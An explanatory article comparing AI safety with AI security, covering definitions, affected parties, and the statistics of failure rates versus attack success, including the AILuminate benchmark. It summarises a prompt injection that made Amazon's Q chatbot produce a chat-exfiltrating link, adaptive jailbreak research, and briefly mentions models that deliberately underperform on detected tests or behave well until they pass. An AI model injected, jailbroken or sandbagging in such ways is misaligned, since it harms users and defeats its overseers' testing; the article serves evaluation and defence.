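# Measuring the safety and the security of deployed AI systems, and who is affected when each fails

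## What safety and security mean for an AI system, and who is affected by each

Safety and security mean protection against two broad kinds of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. AI safety, in its narrower sense, concerns the harm a system does while nobody is attacking it, such as when a chatbot gives wrong medical advice or a driverless car misjudges a junction in heavy rain. AI security concerns what an attacker can do to a system or through it, such as stealing the data it holds, feeding it doctored inputs or knocking it offline. The two overlap, and specialists disagree about where one stops and the other starts. Much of the disagreement is about words, but it affects test results, because testers look for the harms they think the word covers and the results leave out any harm that nobody looked for.

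*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes a driverless car that is safe under normal conditions but insecure, because a hacker can take it over remotely. It also describes a medical model that resists data theft but has biases that make it unsafe, for instance because it misdiagnoses some groups of patients more often than others. A regulator who studied only the car's crash record would find nothing wrong until an attack. A hospital could hire specialists to break into the medical model and learn of no weaknesses while the misdiagnoses continued. The two failures also harm different people. The hijacked car endangers everyone on the road, not just its passengers, while the biased model harms patients who may not know that software assessed them.

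### Drawing the line by intent

Lin and colleagues at Ohio State University distinguish AI safety from AI security by whether the harm is intended. They define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. AI security is its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A security problem requires three things: a valuable asset (the model, the data or the function it performs), an adversary who wants to steal or subvert it, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit.

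Lin and colleagues use an example from computer networks to show why intent matters to an engineer even when the damage is the same. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, along with a checksum, a short number that a public formula derives from the message. Bob applies the formula to the message he received and compares the two numbers. If noise has flipped a few bits, the numbers will almost certainly differ. But Eve, who wants to change the message, can alter it, apply the same formula to her version and forward both, and Bob's comparison will succeed. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, a number that depends on both the message and a secret key that only she and Bob hold. Eve cannot compute a matching code without the key. Even if Eve altered the message exactly as noise might have, a checksum that had caught every burst of noise for ten years would give Bob no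 protection against her and no evidence about her.

Security engineers classify the damage an attacker can do by whether it affects confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see restricted information. Integrity means that the system and its data serve their purpose and are not altered without authorisation. Availability means that the system works when people need it. Lin and colleagues give the example of an attacker who disrupts availability by flooding the channels cars use to communicate with their surroundings.

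*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies confidentiality and integrity to language models. Confidential material includes the logs of users' conversations, the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot, and the training data, some of which attackers have extracted word for word. Integrity fails when someone poisons the training data, or when a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent (a jailbreak). It also fails when a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as a web page or an email (a prompt injection). One attack can breach integrity and then confidentiality. Qi and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Rehberger (2024) used a prompt injection to make Amazon's business chatbot, Q, produce a malicious link. A user who clicked on it would have sent the chat history to the attacker's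 server.

### Drawing the line by what needs protection

Qi and colleagues instead distinguish safety from security by what each is meant to protect. Safety aims to prevent harm that a system might inflict on the outside world, while security aims to protect the system against harm and exploitation by malicious outsiders. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, credits the assurance researchers Bloomfield and Rushby with a shorter version, in which safety concerns a system's harmful effects on its environment and security concerns the environment's harmful effects on the system. Zhao warns that this is not a complete definition. The distinction Qi and colleagues draw still involves intent, since it mentions malicious outsiders, but they treat the presence of an attacker as a separate dimension of comparison. They also compare how each field frames its problems (averages for accidents,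 the worst case for attacks) and how law and government handle each.

The two distinctions, one based on intent and the other on what needs protection, classify many failures the same way, but they differ on a hijacked car that hits a pedestrian. Judged by intent, the whole event is a security failure because an attacker caused it. Judged by what needs protection, the hijacking is a security failure and the pedestrian's injury is a safety failure, because the harm has moved from the car's controls to the street. Qi and colleagues describe this causal chain and conclude that security is often a precondition of safety. Lin and colleagues, in a passage on how the two fields depend on each other, also call the hijacking a security breach and the crash a safety failure. This fits poorly with their own definition, because nothing about the crash was unintended.

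Definitions of safety and security also differ on harmless jailbreaks. Sceptics about jailbreak research often argue that a tricked chatbot's bomb-making instructions are naive and impractical, so nobody is in danger. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is a critical property of the system, so an attacker who breaks it has caused a security failure even if the answer is useless. But suppose the attacker is a bored teenager who wants to see what happens. It is hard to identify an adversary under the intent definition, and with no harm done there is no safety failure either. Under the other definition, this is still a security failure because the guardrail was broken. Qi and colleagues admit that the case is grey, since casual users do feed systems adversarial input out of curiosity or for amusement, and they cite the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example.

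Deliberate misuse without a break-in is hard to classify as a safety or a security failure. Suppose a fraudster asks a chatbot, in plain words, for a hundred scam emails, and it writes them. Lin and colleagues list the prevention of intentional misuse among the tasks of chatbot security, but the fraudster has not attacked the chatbot's data, algorithms or operations. If failures are classified by who or what is harmed, this is a safety failure.

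The most useful way to separate safety failures from security failures, when deciding what to measure, is by whether anyone attacked the system. A safety failure is harm that an AI system causes in use without anyone attacking it, and a security failure is a breach of the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability by an adversary. The hijacked car is a security failure whose victims include a pedestrian. The scam emails are a safety failure that a tester could have found by typing ordinary requests. The teenager's jailbreak is a security failure that hurt nobody, provided he counts as an adversary. For testing purposes he should, because the same input would work for someone with worse intentions. This distinction also has the advantage of not assuming who was hurt, which an analyst has to find out separately.

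The wording of a rule also doesn't show whether it is a safety or a security requirement. That depends on which source of risk one has in mind. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a paper on software checks for AI agents, gives the example of a shop whose refunds above $50 require approval. A customer might trick the shop's AI agent into breaking the rule, or the agent might break it by mistake, and the shop loses the same amount either way. The paper does not use the distinction to decide which rules to study. That is reasonable for its purpose, because a hard check that stops every unapproved refund works in both cases. Measuring how often the agent breaks the rule without such a check still requires two tests, one with honest customers and one with dishonest ones.

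### Umbrella terms and official definitions

Some of the most widely read documents in the field use "safety" broadly. The glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", and security as resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. Safety therefore covers both chatbots that make things up and criminals who use AI to write scams. Lin and colleagues, who object to this breadth in the 2025 edition, trace it to the field's history. From the mid-2000s, people worried mainly about hypothetical machines far more capable than humans, and "AI safety" meant protecting humanity from them, however the harm might arise.

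Qi and colleagues report two other ways of relating safety and security. Hendrycks and co-authors, in a survey of unsolved problems in machine learning safety, count many security problems as part of AI safety. Thacker, writing in 2023 from the security side, treats AI safety as part of AI security. Qi and colleagues warn that groups who each think their own usage is normal may misunderstand each other. Academics could call for regulation of "AI safety" and assume that it includes attacks, while officials who are used to keeping the words apart write rules that cover accidents but not attacks.

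Companies have added their own definitions. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) bases security on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and adds accountability. It defines safety as ethical, reliable, fair and transparent behaviour in line with human values, so an opaque model could fall short without having harmed anyone. NVIDIA's *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) ties safety more closely to harm. It uses safety for undesirable behaviour that can injure users or organisations, and security for adversarial threats and misuse. The paper then studies how security affects users' safety, as in the earlier example of a hijacking that leads to a crash. Some have adopted Lin and colleagues' version, including the survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), which repeats their definition of safety word for word.

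The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats safety and security as separate characteristics of a trustworthy system. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, a safe system is one that does not, "under defined conditions", lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. A secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. The safety definition does not specify causes, so whether a system counts as safe depends on which conditions are defined. The car from the opening example is unsafe if those conditions include a hacker, but safe if they cover only traffic and weather. NIST also distinguishes security from resilience, which is a system's ability to recover when something unforeseen goes wrong. Security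 includes that recovery as well as avoiding attacks, protecting against them and responding to them. Many organisations that do not read academic papers read the framework voluntarily, and NIST is now revising it.

"AI security" is also ambiguous. As *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, some people mean protecting AI systems against cyber threats, and others mean what advanced AI implies for national security. In *AI Security*, a short blog post from November, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) divides the subject into security of AI, security with AI and security from AI, and urges researchers to know which one they are working on. He does not define these phrases, but the first seems to mean defending AI systems, the second using AI to defend other things, and the third defending people against what AI does or lets others do. If so, the third includes much of what other writers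 call safety, and only the first matches confidentiality, integrity and availability of the AI system itself.

### Where the two words came from

Older industries separated safety from security long before anyone applied the words to AI. In nuclear power, as Qi and colleagues recount, negotiators addressed accidents and malicious acts in separate treaties, and separate laws and information-sharing practices developed around each. In aviation, safety means strict aircraft standards and operating procedures, while security means passenger screening, reinforced cockpit doors and air police. Each has its own experts. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggested in 2023 that the nuclear safety and security communities would benefit from working together more.

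AI research adopted some of this division. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", and the US defence research agency DARPA funded that research under another programme. The split also appears in developers' documents. Qi and colleagues searched a 2023 technical report on a large language model by Touvron and colleagues and found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in a discussion of attacks on AI. A word count is crude evidence, because a report can discuss jailbreaks without using the word "security", but Qi and colleagues also found that such reports seldom treat adversarial weaknesses systematically.

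Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Russian does the same with *bezopasnost*. This caused trouble in nuclear diplomacy, where American officials had to specify which of the two they were offering to share. They could often share safety techniques with other countries, but sharing security techniques might have revealed weak points in their own installations. Zhao, of Wuhan University, wants Chinese engineers to use *anquan* only for safety and *anbao*, which connotes guarding, for security.

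In a hypothetical example from Zhao, the makers of a driverless car present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which claims that they have dealt with every hazard they identified. An attacker then bypasses the signature check on over-the-air software updates and installs an update that changes how the car's perception works, which defeats the safety claim. Reviewers whose papers use *anquan* for both safety and security may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete, and may never ask for a threat model (a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what access, skill and money they have) or for evidence about the signature check. Zhao offers no data on how real reviewers behave. Still, English-speaking reviewers who use "safety" to cover both could make the same omission.

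The British government founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to evaluate risks from the most advanced models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee chair that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government's press release on the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a team on criminal misuse, in partnership with the Home Office. Security here mostly means national security and policing. In Kyle's examples, criminals use an AI system to harm others rather than attack the system itself.

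How much changed besides the name is debatable. According to The Independent, Kyle insisted that the work would not change, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. The government also still recognised accidental harm. A written ministerial statement of 24 February 2025, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, warned of risks from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people who misuse them. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which fits either name.

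Kyle's department did announce that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that this could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". Those people would include the patients of the biased medical model. In the United States, the White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), according to a notice on the framework.

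### Who bears the harm

An affected party is anyone harmed by a failure, whether or not they use or own the system. The developer builds the model or system. The deployer, such as a hospital or taxi company, puts it to use with its own customers, staff or patients. The user works with it directly. A third party is a person or organisation that the system affects but that neither uses nor runs it. The final group is the people whose data the system holds, who may also belong to any of the other groups or have no other connection with the system. The table gives the typical position of each group.

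| Affected party | A safety failure typically costs them | A security failure typically costs them | What they would want measured | Did they choose it, and can they leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Injury, bad advice, lost money or time | Exposed conversations, hijacked accounts | Failure rate on tasks like their own; how easily an outsider can redirect the system | Usually chose it; can leave unless an employer requires it |
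| Deployer | Compensation, lost customers | Stolen records, fraud, an outage | Failure rate among its own customers; success of attacks on its own installation | Chose it; leaving is expensive once work depends on it |
| Developer | Recalls, lawsuits, lost reputation | A stolen model or stolen training data, lost reputation | Failures across all deployments; attacks that work on many customers at once | Built it; can change or withdraw it |
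| Third party | Injury or loss from a system someone else runs | Injury or loss when an attacker turns that system on them | Harm to outsiders in ordinary use; what a hijacked system can reach | Did not choose it; often cannot avoid it |
| People whose data the system holds | Wrong decisions about them; disclosure of their details by accident | Theft of their details, which nobody can undo | Disclosures in ordinary use; how much an attacker can extract | Often nobody asked them; withdrawal is hard after training |

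Many people can be harmed by both safety and security failures. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car can suffer the same injury whether the software misread the crossing or a hacker took control. A patient whose doctor consults a diagnostic model is a third party, because she neither uses nor runs it, but she can be harmed if the model misses her tumour or if a thief publishes the records it holds about her. She therefore has reason to want both safety and security measured, since a good result on one does not reassure her about the other.

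An injured person's chances of redress may differ between safety and security failures. Qi and colleagues discuss how US law might treat each, though they caution that the law on AI is unsettled. A company could be liable if it installed no safety guardrails and its model then failed and caused tangible harm. If the company followed best practice and users bypassed the guardrails to use the model for harm, a court might find that the attack broke the causal link between the company and the injury. The company could also argue that it is hard to fault its precautions when the industry has no settled practice against such attacks.

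The differences in the last column of the table affect how useful a published measurement is to each reader. A deployer can compare the figures for two products and buy the better one, but a pedestrian has no such choice and depends on a regulator to demand the figures and act on them. A single figure is rarely enough even for all the parties who can choose. NIST notes that a developer may see a system's characteristics differently from a deployer. A developer's average over all patients can look excellent while a hospital that mainly treats a group the system serves poorly sees many more errors. This is a reason to break results down by group, as NIST allows for in its discussion of accuracy.

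The term "red-teaming" can also mislead deployers. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that in cybersecurity a red team stages a realistic attack to find out whether an organisation can detect it and respond. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs. A hospital manager who reads that a supplier has "red-teamed" its model could easily assume that someone tested the defences around the patient records, when the testers only tried to make the model produce offensive or dangerous outputs.

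Engineers can also easily overlook users and deployers when they decide what counts as the "system". *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a reply to the first International AI Safety Report, criticises that report's glossary for describing a system as models plus components such as interfaces and filters, without the people who use it. The 2026 glossary still describes a system as models combined with components such as a chat interface. If the system is defined this way, remedies outside it, such as staff training or a ban on certain uses, are not considered. In the case of the biased medical model, whether a misdiagnosis reaches the patient depends partly on whether the doctor knows when to distrust the model, and a test of the software alone cannot measure that.

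Safety and security overlap most clearly on privacy and on the use of people's data for training without their consent. This puts the people whose data a system holds in the most awkward position, and they may also regard different parties as adversaries than the system's operator does. Qi and colleagues observe that an outside company providing an AI service may itself act as an adversary, since it can read everything on its servers. A patient may want protection from that company, but a hospital, which sees it as a supplier, may leave it out of its own threat model.

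## Why a failure rate and resistance to attack are different quantities

A system's failure rate measures how often it harms people when nobody is attacking it, averaged over the ways people ordinarily use it. Its resistance to attack depends on the worst result an attacker could get from anything they could try. A system can have a very low failure rate and still allow severe harm under attack, because one input that rarely comes up in ordinary use may be enough to cause that harm.

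### An average and a maximum

A safety measurement estimates expected harm over the inputs a system meets in ordinary use:

$$S = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[h(x)] = \sum_x D(x)\,h(x)$$

Here $x$ is an input, such as a question to a chatbot or the scene in front of a driverless car. $D$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs, so $D(x)$ is the share of uses in which $x$ occurs. The function $h(x)$ is the average harm the system does when it receives $x$, because many AI systems respond differently to the same input on different occasions. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means expected value, which is the sum on the right. If every failure counts as 1 and everything else as 0, $S$ is the failure rate.

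A security measurement concerns the greatest harm an attacker can cause within a given budget:

$$V(B) = \max_{a \in A(B)} H(a)$$

$B$ is the attacker's budget of attempts, time or money. $A(B)$ is the set of attacks possible with that budget and the access and skill the threat model assumes. An attack $a$ is a whole plan, including how the attacker changes tactics after a failed attempt, and $H(a)$ is its average harm. If harm is scored as 1 when the attacker reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, $V(B)$ is the success rate of the best attack in $A(B)$.

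$D$ does not appear in the second formula because an attacker chooses the inputs, regardless of how rarely anyone else would type them.

Qi and colleagues draw the same contrast in how engineers improve a system. Reducing accidents is a risk minimisation problem. Engineers collect examples of likely user requests and adjust the model to reduce its average loss on them. Defending against attackers is a minimax problem, in which engineers try to minimise the largest loss an adversary can inflict. Accidental risks stay fairly stable once someone has identified them, so past data are a decent guide to them, apart from the occasional "black swan". Past data are much less useful against attackers, who keep changing their methods. Security researchers also judge results in a more binary way, because a single working attack can discredit a defence, whereas one more accident barely changes an average.

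### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a developer tests an AI assistant on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent prompts all pass is $(1-p)^n$. That chance is 5% when $p$ is roughly $3/n$, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the assistant fails on no more than about 3 in 10,000 prompts. If the assistant is used 10 million times a day, that still allows up to about 3,000 failures daily.

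Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this kind of arithmetic to defend safety benchmarks (standard sets of test prompts) against critics who consider them nearly worthless. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, a tester needs 299 prompts to bring the chance of seeing no failures below 5%. If it fails on one prompt in 10,000, the tester needs almost 30,000, and a test of 10,000 would show no failures 37% of the time. Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% failure rate.

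The rule of three assumes that the prompts are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one will probably handle the rest. Kaur applies a standard correction in which $n$ prompts in groups of $m$ count as only $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ measures how closely results within a group agree. Suppose the developer's 10,000 prompts came in groups of 10 with $\rho = 0.1$. They would count as about 5,300 independent prompts, and the ceiling would rise from 3,000 failures a day to about 5,700. Kaur treats the correction as a rough approximation, but related prompts always make a result with no failures weaker evidence.

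The rule also covers only inputs like those in the test. Kaur compared two well-known benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is unsurprising for benchmarks of misuse, and Kaur notes that they might still resemble real attacks, for which no large public collection seems to exist. But a clean result on such a benchmark gives no upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use unless the tester can show that the two kinds of input are related. The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars, with miles as the trials instead of prompts, and it means that they need very long test drives.

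Now suppose that the assistant has one hidden weakness, a combination of words that makes it fail every time and that turns up in one ordinary input in a million. The chance that 10,000 random prompts all miss it is $(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}$, or about 99%, and a 95% chance of finding it would require about 3 million prompts. At 10 million uses a day, the weakness causes about 10 accidental failures daily, and the developer might reasonably decide that other problems matter more. But an attacker might find the combination by reading an online forum, and would then succeed on every attempt. The weakness adds one in a million to $S$, and it raises $V(B)$ to 1 if the budget $B$ is enough to find it.

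### Who is behind the average

An average can also hide who is harmed when there is no attacker at all. Suppose that 1% of the assistant's users meet a failure rate of 10%, perhaps because they write in a language it handles poorly, while everyone else meets a rate of 0.1%. The overall rate is

$$0.01 \times 10\% + 0.99 \times 0.1\% \approx 0.2\%$$

If all users are equally active, the system fails about 19,900 times a day, and about 10,000 of those failures affect the 1%. A test of 10,000 random prompts would include only about 100 from that group. The tester would expect about 20 failures, roughly half of them from those 100 prompts, but would notice the pattern only if they recorded which group each prompt came from. Even if all 100 passed, the group's failure rate could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three. To set the same ceiling on the group's rate as on the overall rate, the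 tester would need 10,000 prompts from that group alone.

A developer who wants to protect such users can report the highest rate in any group alongside the average. This is also a maximum, but the tester can find it by examining each group on a short list, and no such list exists for an attacker's options.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

When failures are rare, most random samples contain none, so researchers have looked for more efficient methods. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by asking models each of 313 harmful requests many times, in plain words and without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once. After 10,000 answers to each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Asking each question once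 therefore shows very little about the rare answers.

Sampling ten thousand answers per question takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. They altered the model's internal workings to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, then sampled from that version. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, divided by how likely the unsafe version was. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the failure rate for one phrasing does not reliably predict the rate for another.

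In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast risk in a large deployment. For each test query they estimate the probability $p$ that the model produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it usually refuses. They convert $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, take the ten queries with the highest scores, and plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The points should lie close to a straight line, which they extend to forecast the risk from the most dangerous query among, say, 90,000 when the test contained only 900. In that setting, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk.

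A factor of ten is a wide margin, and a line fitted to ten points depends heavily on which queries were in the test. When Jones and colleagues forecast the risk of the most dangerous query, they underestimated it about a third of the time. They also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries and that nobody adapts to the model's answers. The most dangerous of 90,000 random queries is closer to a worst case than an average is, but it still depends on the query distribution $D$, and attackers do not pick their queries at random.

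Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the need for an unsafe version by devoting more of their samples to half-finished answers that look likely to end in failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found in small models that the best estimation method depends on the deployment. Methods that tend to overestimate a risk do better where underestimating it is the worse mistake.

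### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If an attack works 2% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is $1 - 0.98^{100}$, or about 87%. A 2% failure rate that sounds tolerable to a deployer therefore offers little protection against a patient attacker.

A 2% success rate per attempt gives about an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts if the attempts are independent, but they may not be. Suppose the attack always works on 2% of installations and never on the others. One attempt on a random installation still succeeds 2% of the time, but 100 attempts on the same installation are no more likely to succeed than one. If the attacker instead learns from each refusal, later attempts have better odds, and the chance of at least one success can rise well above 87%.

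The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan in which attackers got past an earlier Anthropic model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The gap at 100 suggests that some targets were much harder than others, so repeating an attack on them achieved little. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives much lower rates for Opus 5, at 0.2% on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, where independence would predict about 3%.

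Whether outcomes are independent matters less when an attacker does not care which users are affected. If a doctored email hijacks an assistant 0.2% of the time and the attacker sends it to 100,000 users, the expected number of victims is 200, with or without independence. An individual user may accept a 1 in 500 risk, but the company that runs the assistant has to expect a serious incident.

### Attackers who adapt

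A tester cannot try every attack in $A(B)$, and someone else may find a better one, so the best attack found in a test gives only a lower limit on $V(B)$. A security test in which no attack succeeds is therefore much weaker evidence than a safety test of the same size with no failures. If 10,000 random prompts produce no failures, we can put an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, whereas 10,000 unsuccessful attacks only let us limit the success rate of attacks drawn from the same source.

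*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how large the difference can be. The researchers tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had allowed almost no successful attacks in their designers' own tests, which had typically used a fixed set of known attacks or automated methods that took no account of the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead designed attacks for each defence and used considerable computing power to improve them. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, and against one the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected subset of tasks, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time.

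The 12 defences faced different tests, so the results cannot be used to rank them. They show that a low score against old attacks can be a poor guide to the score against new ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that failing to break a defence in an experiment never proves it robust. They still see some value in filters that an expert can get past, because these stop some unsophisticated attackers.

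The same caution applies to recent successes. Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 test scenarios for agents that use a web browser, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By the rule of three, attacks could still succeed up to 2.3% of the time, even if future attacks were like those in the test. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, discusses a case in which 6,000 attempts failed. The same rule gives a maximum success rate of 1 in 2,000, but he warns that these failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attack would fail, and advises against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage.

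How much a failed attack shows about a system's security depends on the attacker. Kaur imagines a skilled team that breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones. If the team fails to break a system, the odds that the system is strong rise ninefold. A fixed benchmark would have to run about 4,400 prompts without a failure to give equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the team breaks 90% of weak systems and 85% of strong ones, one failed attack shows little, because the team breaks most systems of either kind. Kaur also warns against counting every prompt in a skilled attack as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. Few developers publish the figures needed to interpret a failed attack, such as how often their testers break a model that they know to be weak.

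### When attack success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that attack success rates often don't show which of two systems is harder to attack. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and the tests measure those quantities accurately.

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of an earlier study that reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a rival. For the 89%, a request counted as a success if the best of 392 answers was harmful, while the 31% came from a single answer per request. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392. They compare this to judging one medical treatment by survival after two years and another by survival after three. They also repeated 160 requests 50 times each without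 any jailbreak, with the model set to vary its answers widely, and got at least one success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although the two studies did not use identical judges.

Testers usually rely on another AI model to judge whether an attack worked, and its mistakes can also create false differences. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, the rate the tester can expect to measure is

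$$\text{TPR} \times \alpha + \text{FPR} \times (1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that both fall to half of all attacks, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Depending on which mistakes the judge makes, the measured rates could be 46% and 60%. A buyer would choose the first system for no good reason.

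Some requests that safety benchmarks treat as harmful are harmless. One benchmark that Chouldechova and colleagues examined included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers helpfully is scored as unsafe, even though its answer puts nobody at risk.

Results for a single model can also vary widely. Schneier gives a success rate of 0.5% for one attempt against Anthropic's Opus 4.8. VentureBeat reports 7.03% per attempt, or 2.09% with extra safeguards on, in a different test that involved coding and an attacker that adapted. These figures may all be correct, but a company that plans to use the model for coding should pay most attention to the coding test. Comparisons within one test are more reliable. On the benchmark that Schneier discusses, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The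 resilience gap is a system's rate of acceptable answers in ordinary use minus its rate under attack. Its weakness, like that of any attack success rate, is that it depends on which attacks the tester chose.

### Objections to the contrast

Safety engineering covers rare worst cases as well as averages. Engineers design bridges for storms that come once a century, and *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) notes that researchers already use simulations to estimate the probability of failure in driverless cars and aircraft collision avoidance. But a once-a-century storm has a frequency, and strengthening one bridge does not send the storm to a weaker one, whereas an attacker who finds one route closed will look for another. The contrast is weakest where engineers have no idea how often a dangerous condition will occur. They may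 then sensibly ignore frequency and plan for the worst condition they can think of, much as a security engineer would.

Insurers put a price on cyberattacks. To calculate the expected loss, an insurer could estimate how many attackers with each budget $B$ will target a client in a year, multiply each number by $V(B)$, the harm such an attacker could do, and add up the results. An ordinary failure rate cannot replace $V(B)$ in this calculation, but $V(B)$ is not enough by itself, because a deployer also needs to know how likely anyone is to attack. Past claims are a less reliable guide than they are for house fires, because the number of attackers depends on the defences, with news of a weakness attracting more of them, and because one new attack could produce claims from thousands of clients at once if they all use the same model.

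A worst-case measure of security is useful only if it limits the attacker's resources. If each independent attempt has even a small chance of success, an attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually succeed, and an attacker with unlimited money can bribe an employee. Cryptographers therefore define security against every attacker with limited computing power. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources to find out whether the defences worked, not to measure the resources needed to break them. A small clinic therefore cannot use their results to judge how well a defence would hold up against a casual attacker. Success rates after one, 10 and 100 attempts are more useful for that purpose, especially if the tester also states the attackers' skill, time and access.

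A model that pursues its own goals is the hardest case for this contrast. It might search for weaknesses in its surroundings as an attacker does, although nobody has attacked it. Any resulting harm is a safety failure under the definitions used here, but randomly sampling ordinary inputs would be a poor way to look for it. The formula for $S$ also assumes that the system responds to an input the same way in testing and in use. Kaur points out that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect, so a test that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety. Singh proves more generally that no finite test can rule out an adversary that behaves normally until the system passes and acts only afterwards. Devices in some cars cheated emissions tests in this way. Testers need to use security methods for agents that can act outside the scope of their task. They have to assess what the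 agent could achieve with its time, tools and access if it tried, and keep monitoring it after it passes.

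## General-purpose chatbots: the same questions asked with and without an attack

A tester can measure a chatbot's safety and its security with one set of questions, by asking each question in plain words and then in a form designed to get past the model's safeguards. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that develops AI benchmarks with companies and universities, has built a test of this kind. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) introduced the consortium's safety benchmark, and *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes the jailbreak benchmark that MLCommons added in October 2025. Both benchmarks use the same scale, so their results help show whether one measurement can stand in for the other.

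### How the benchmark works

Version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark starts with 1,200 prompts in 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, hate, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. The prompts imitate both naive users and users with technical knowledge. The tester sends each prompt to the model unaltered, and a language model acting as judge labels the answer "violating" or "non-violating" according to a written safety standard. Software then rewrites every prompt with each of a set of publicly known jailbreak techniques. The same judge labels the model's answers to the rewritten prompts. For each answer, the judge also receives the original prompt, which shows what the attacker wanted.

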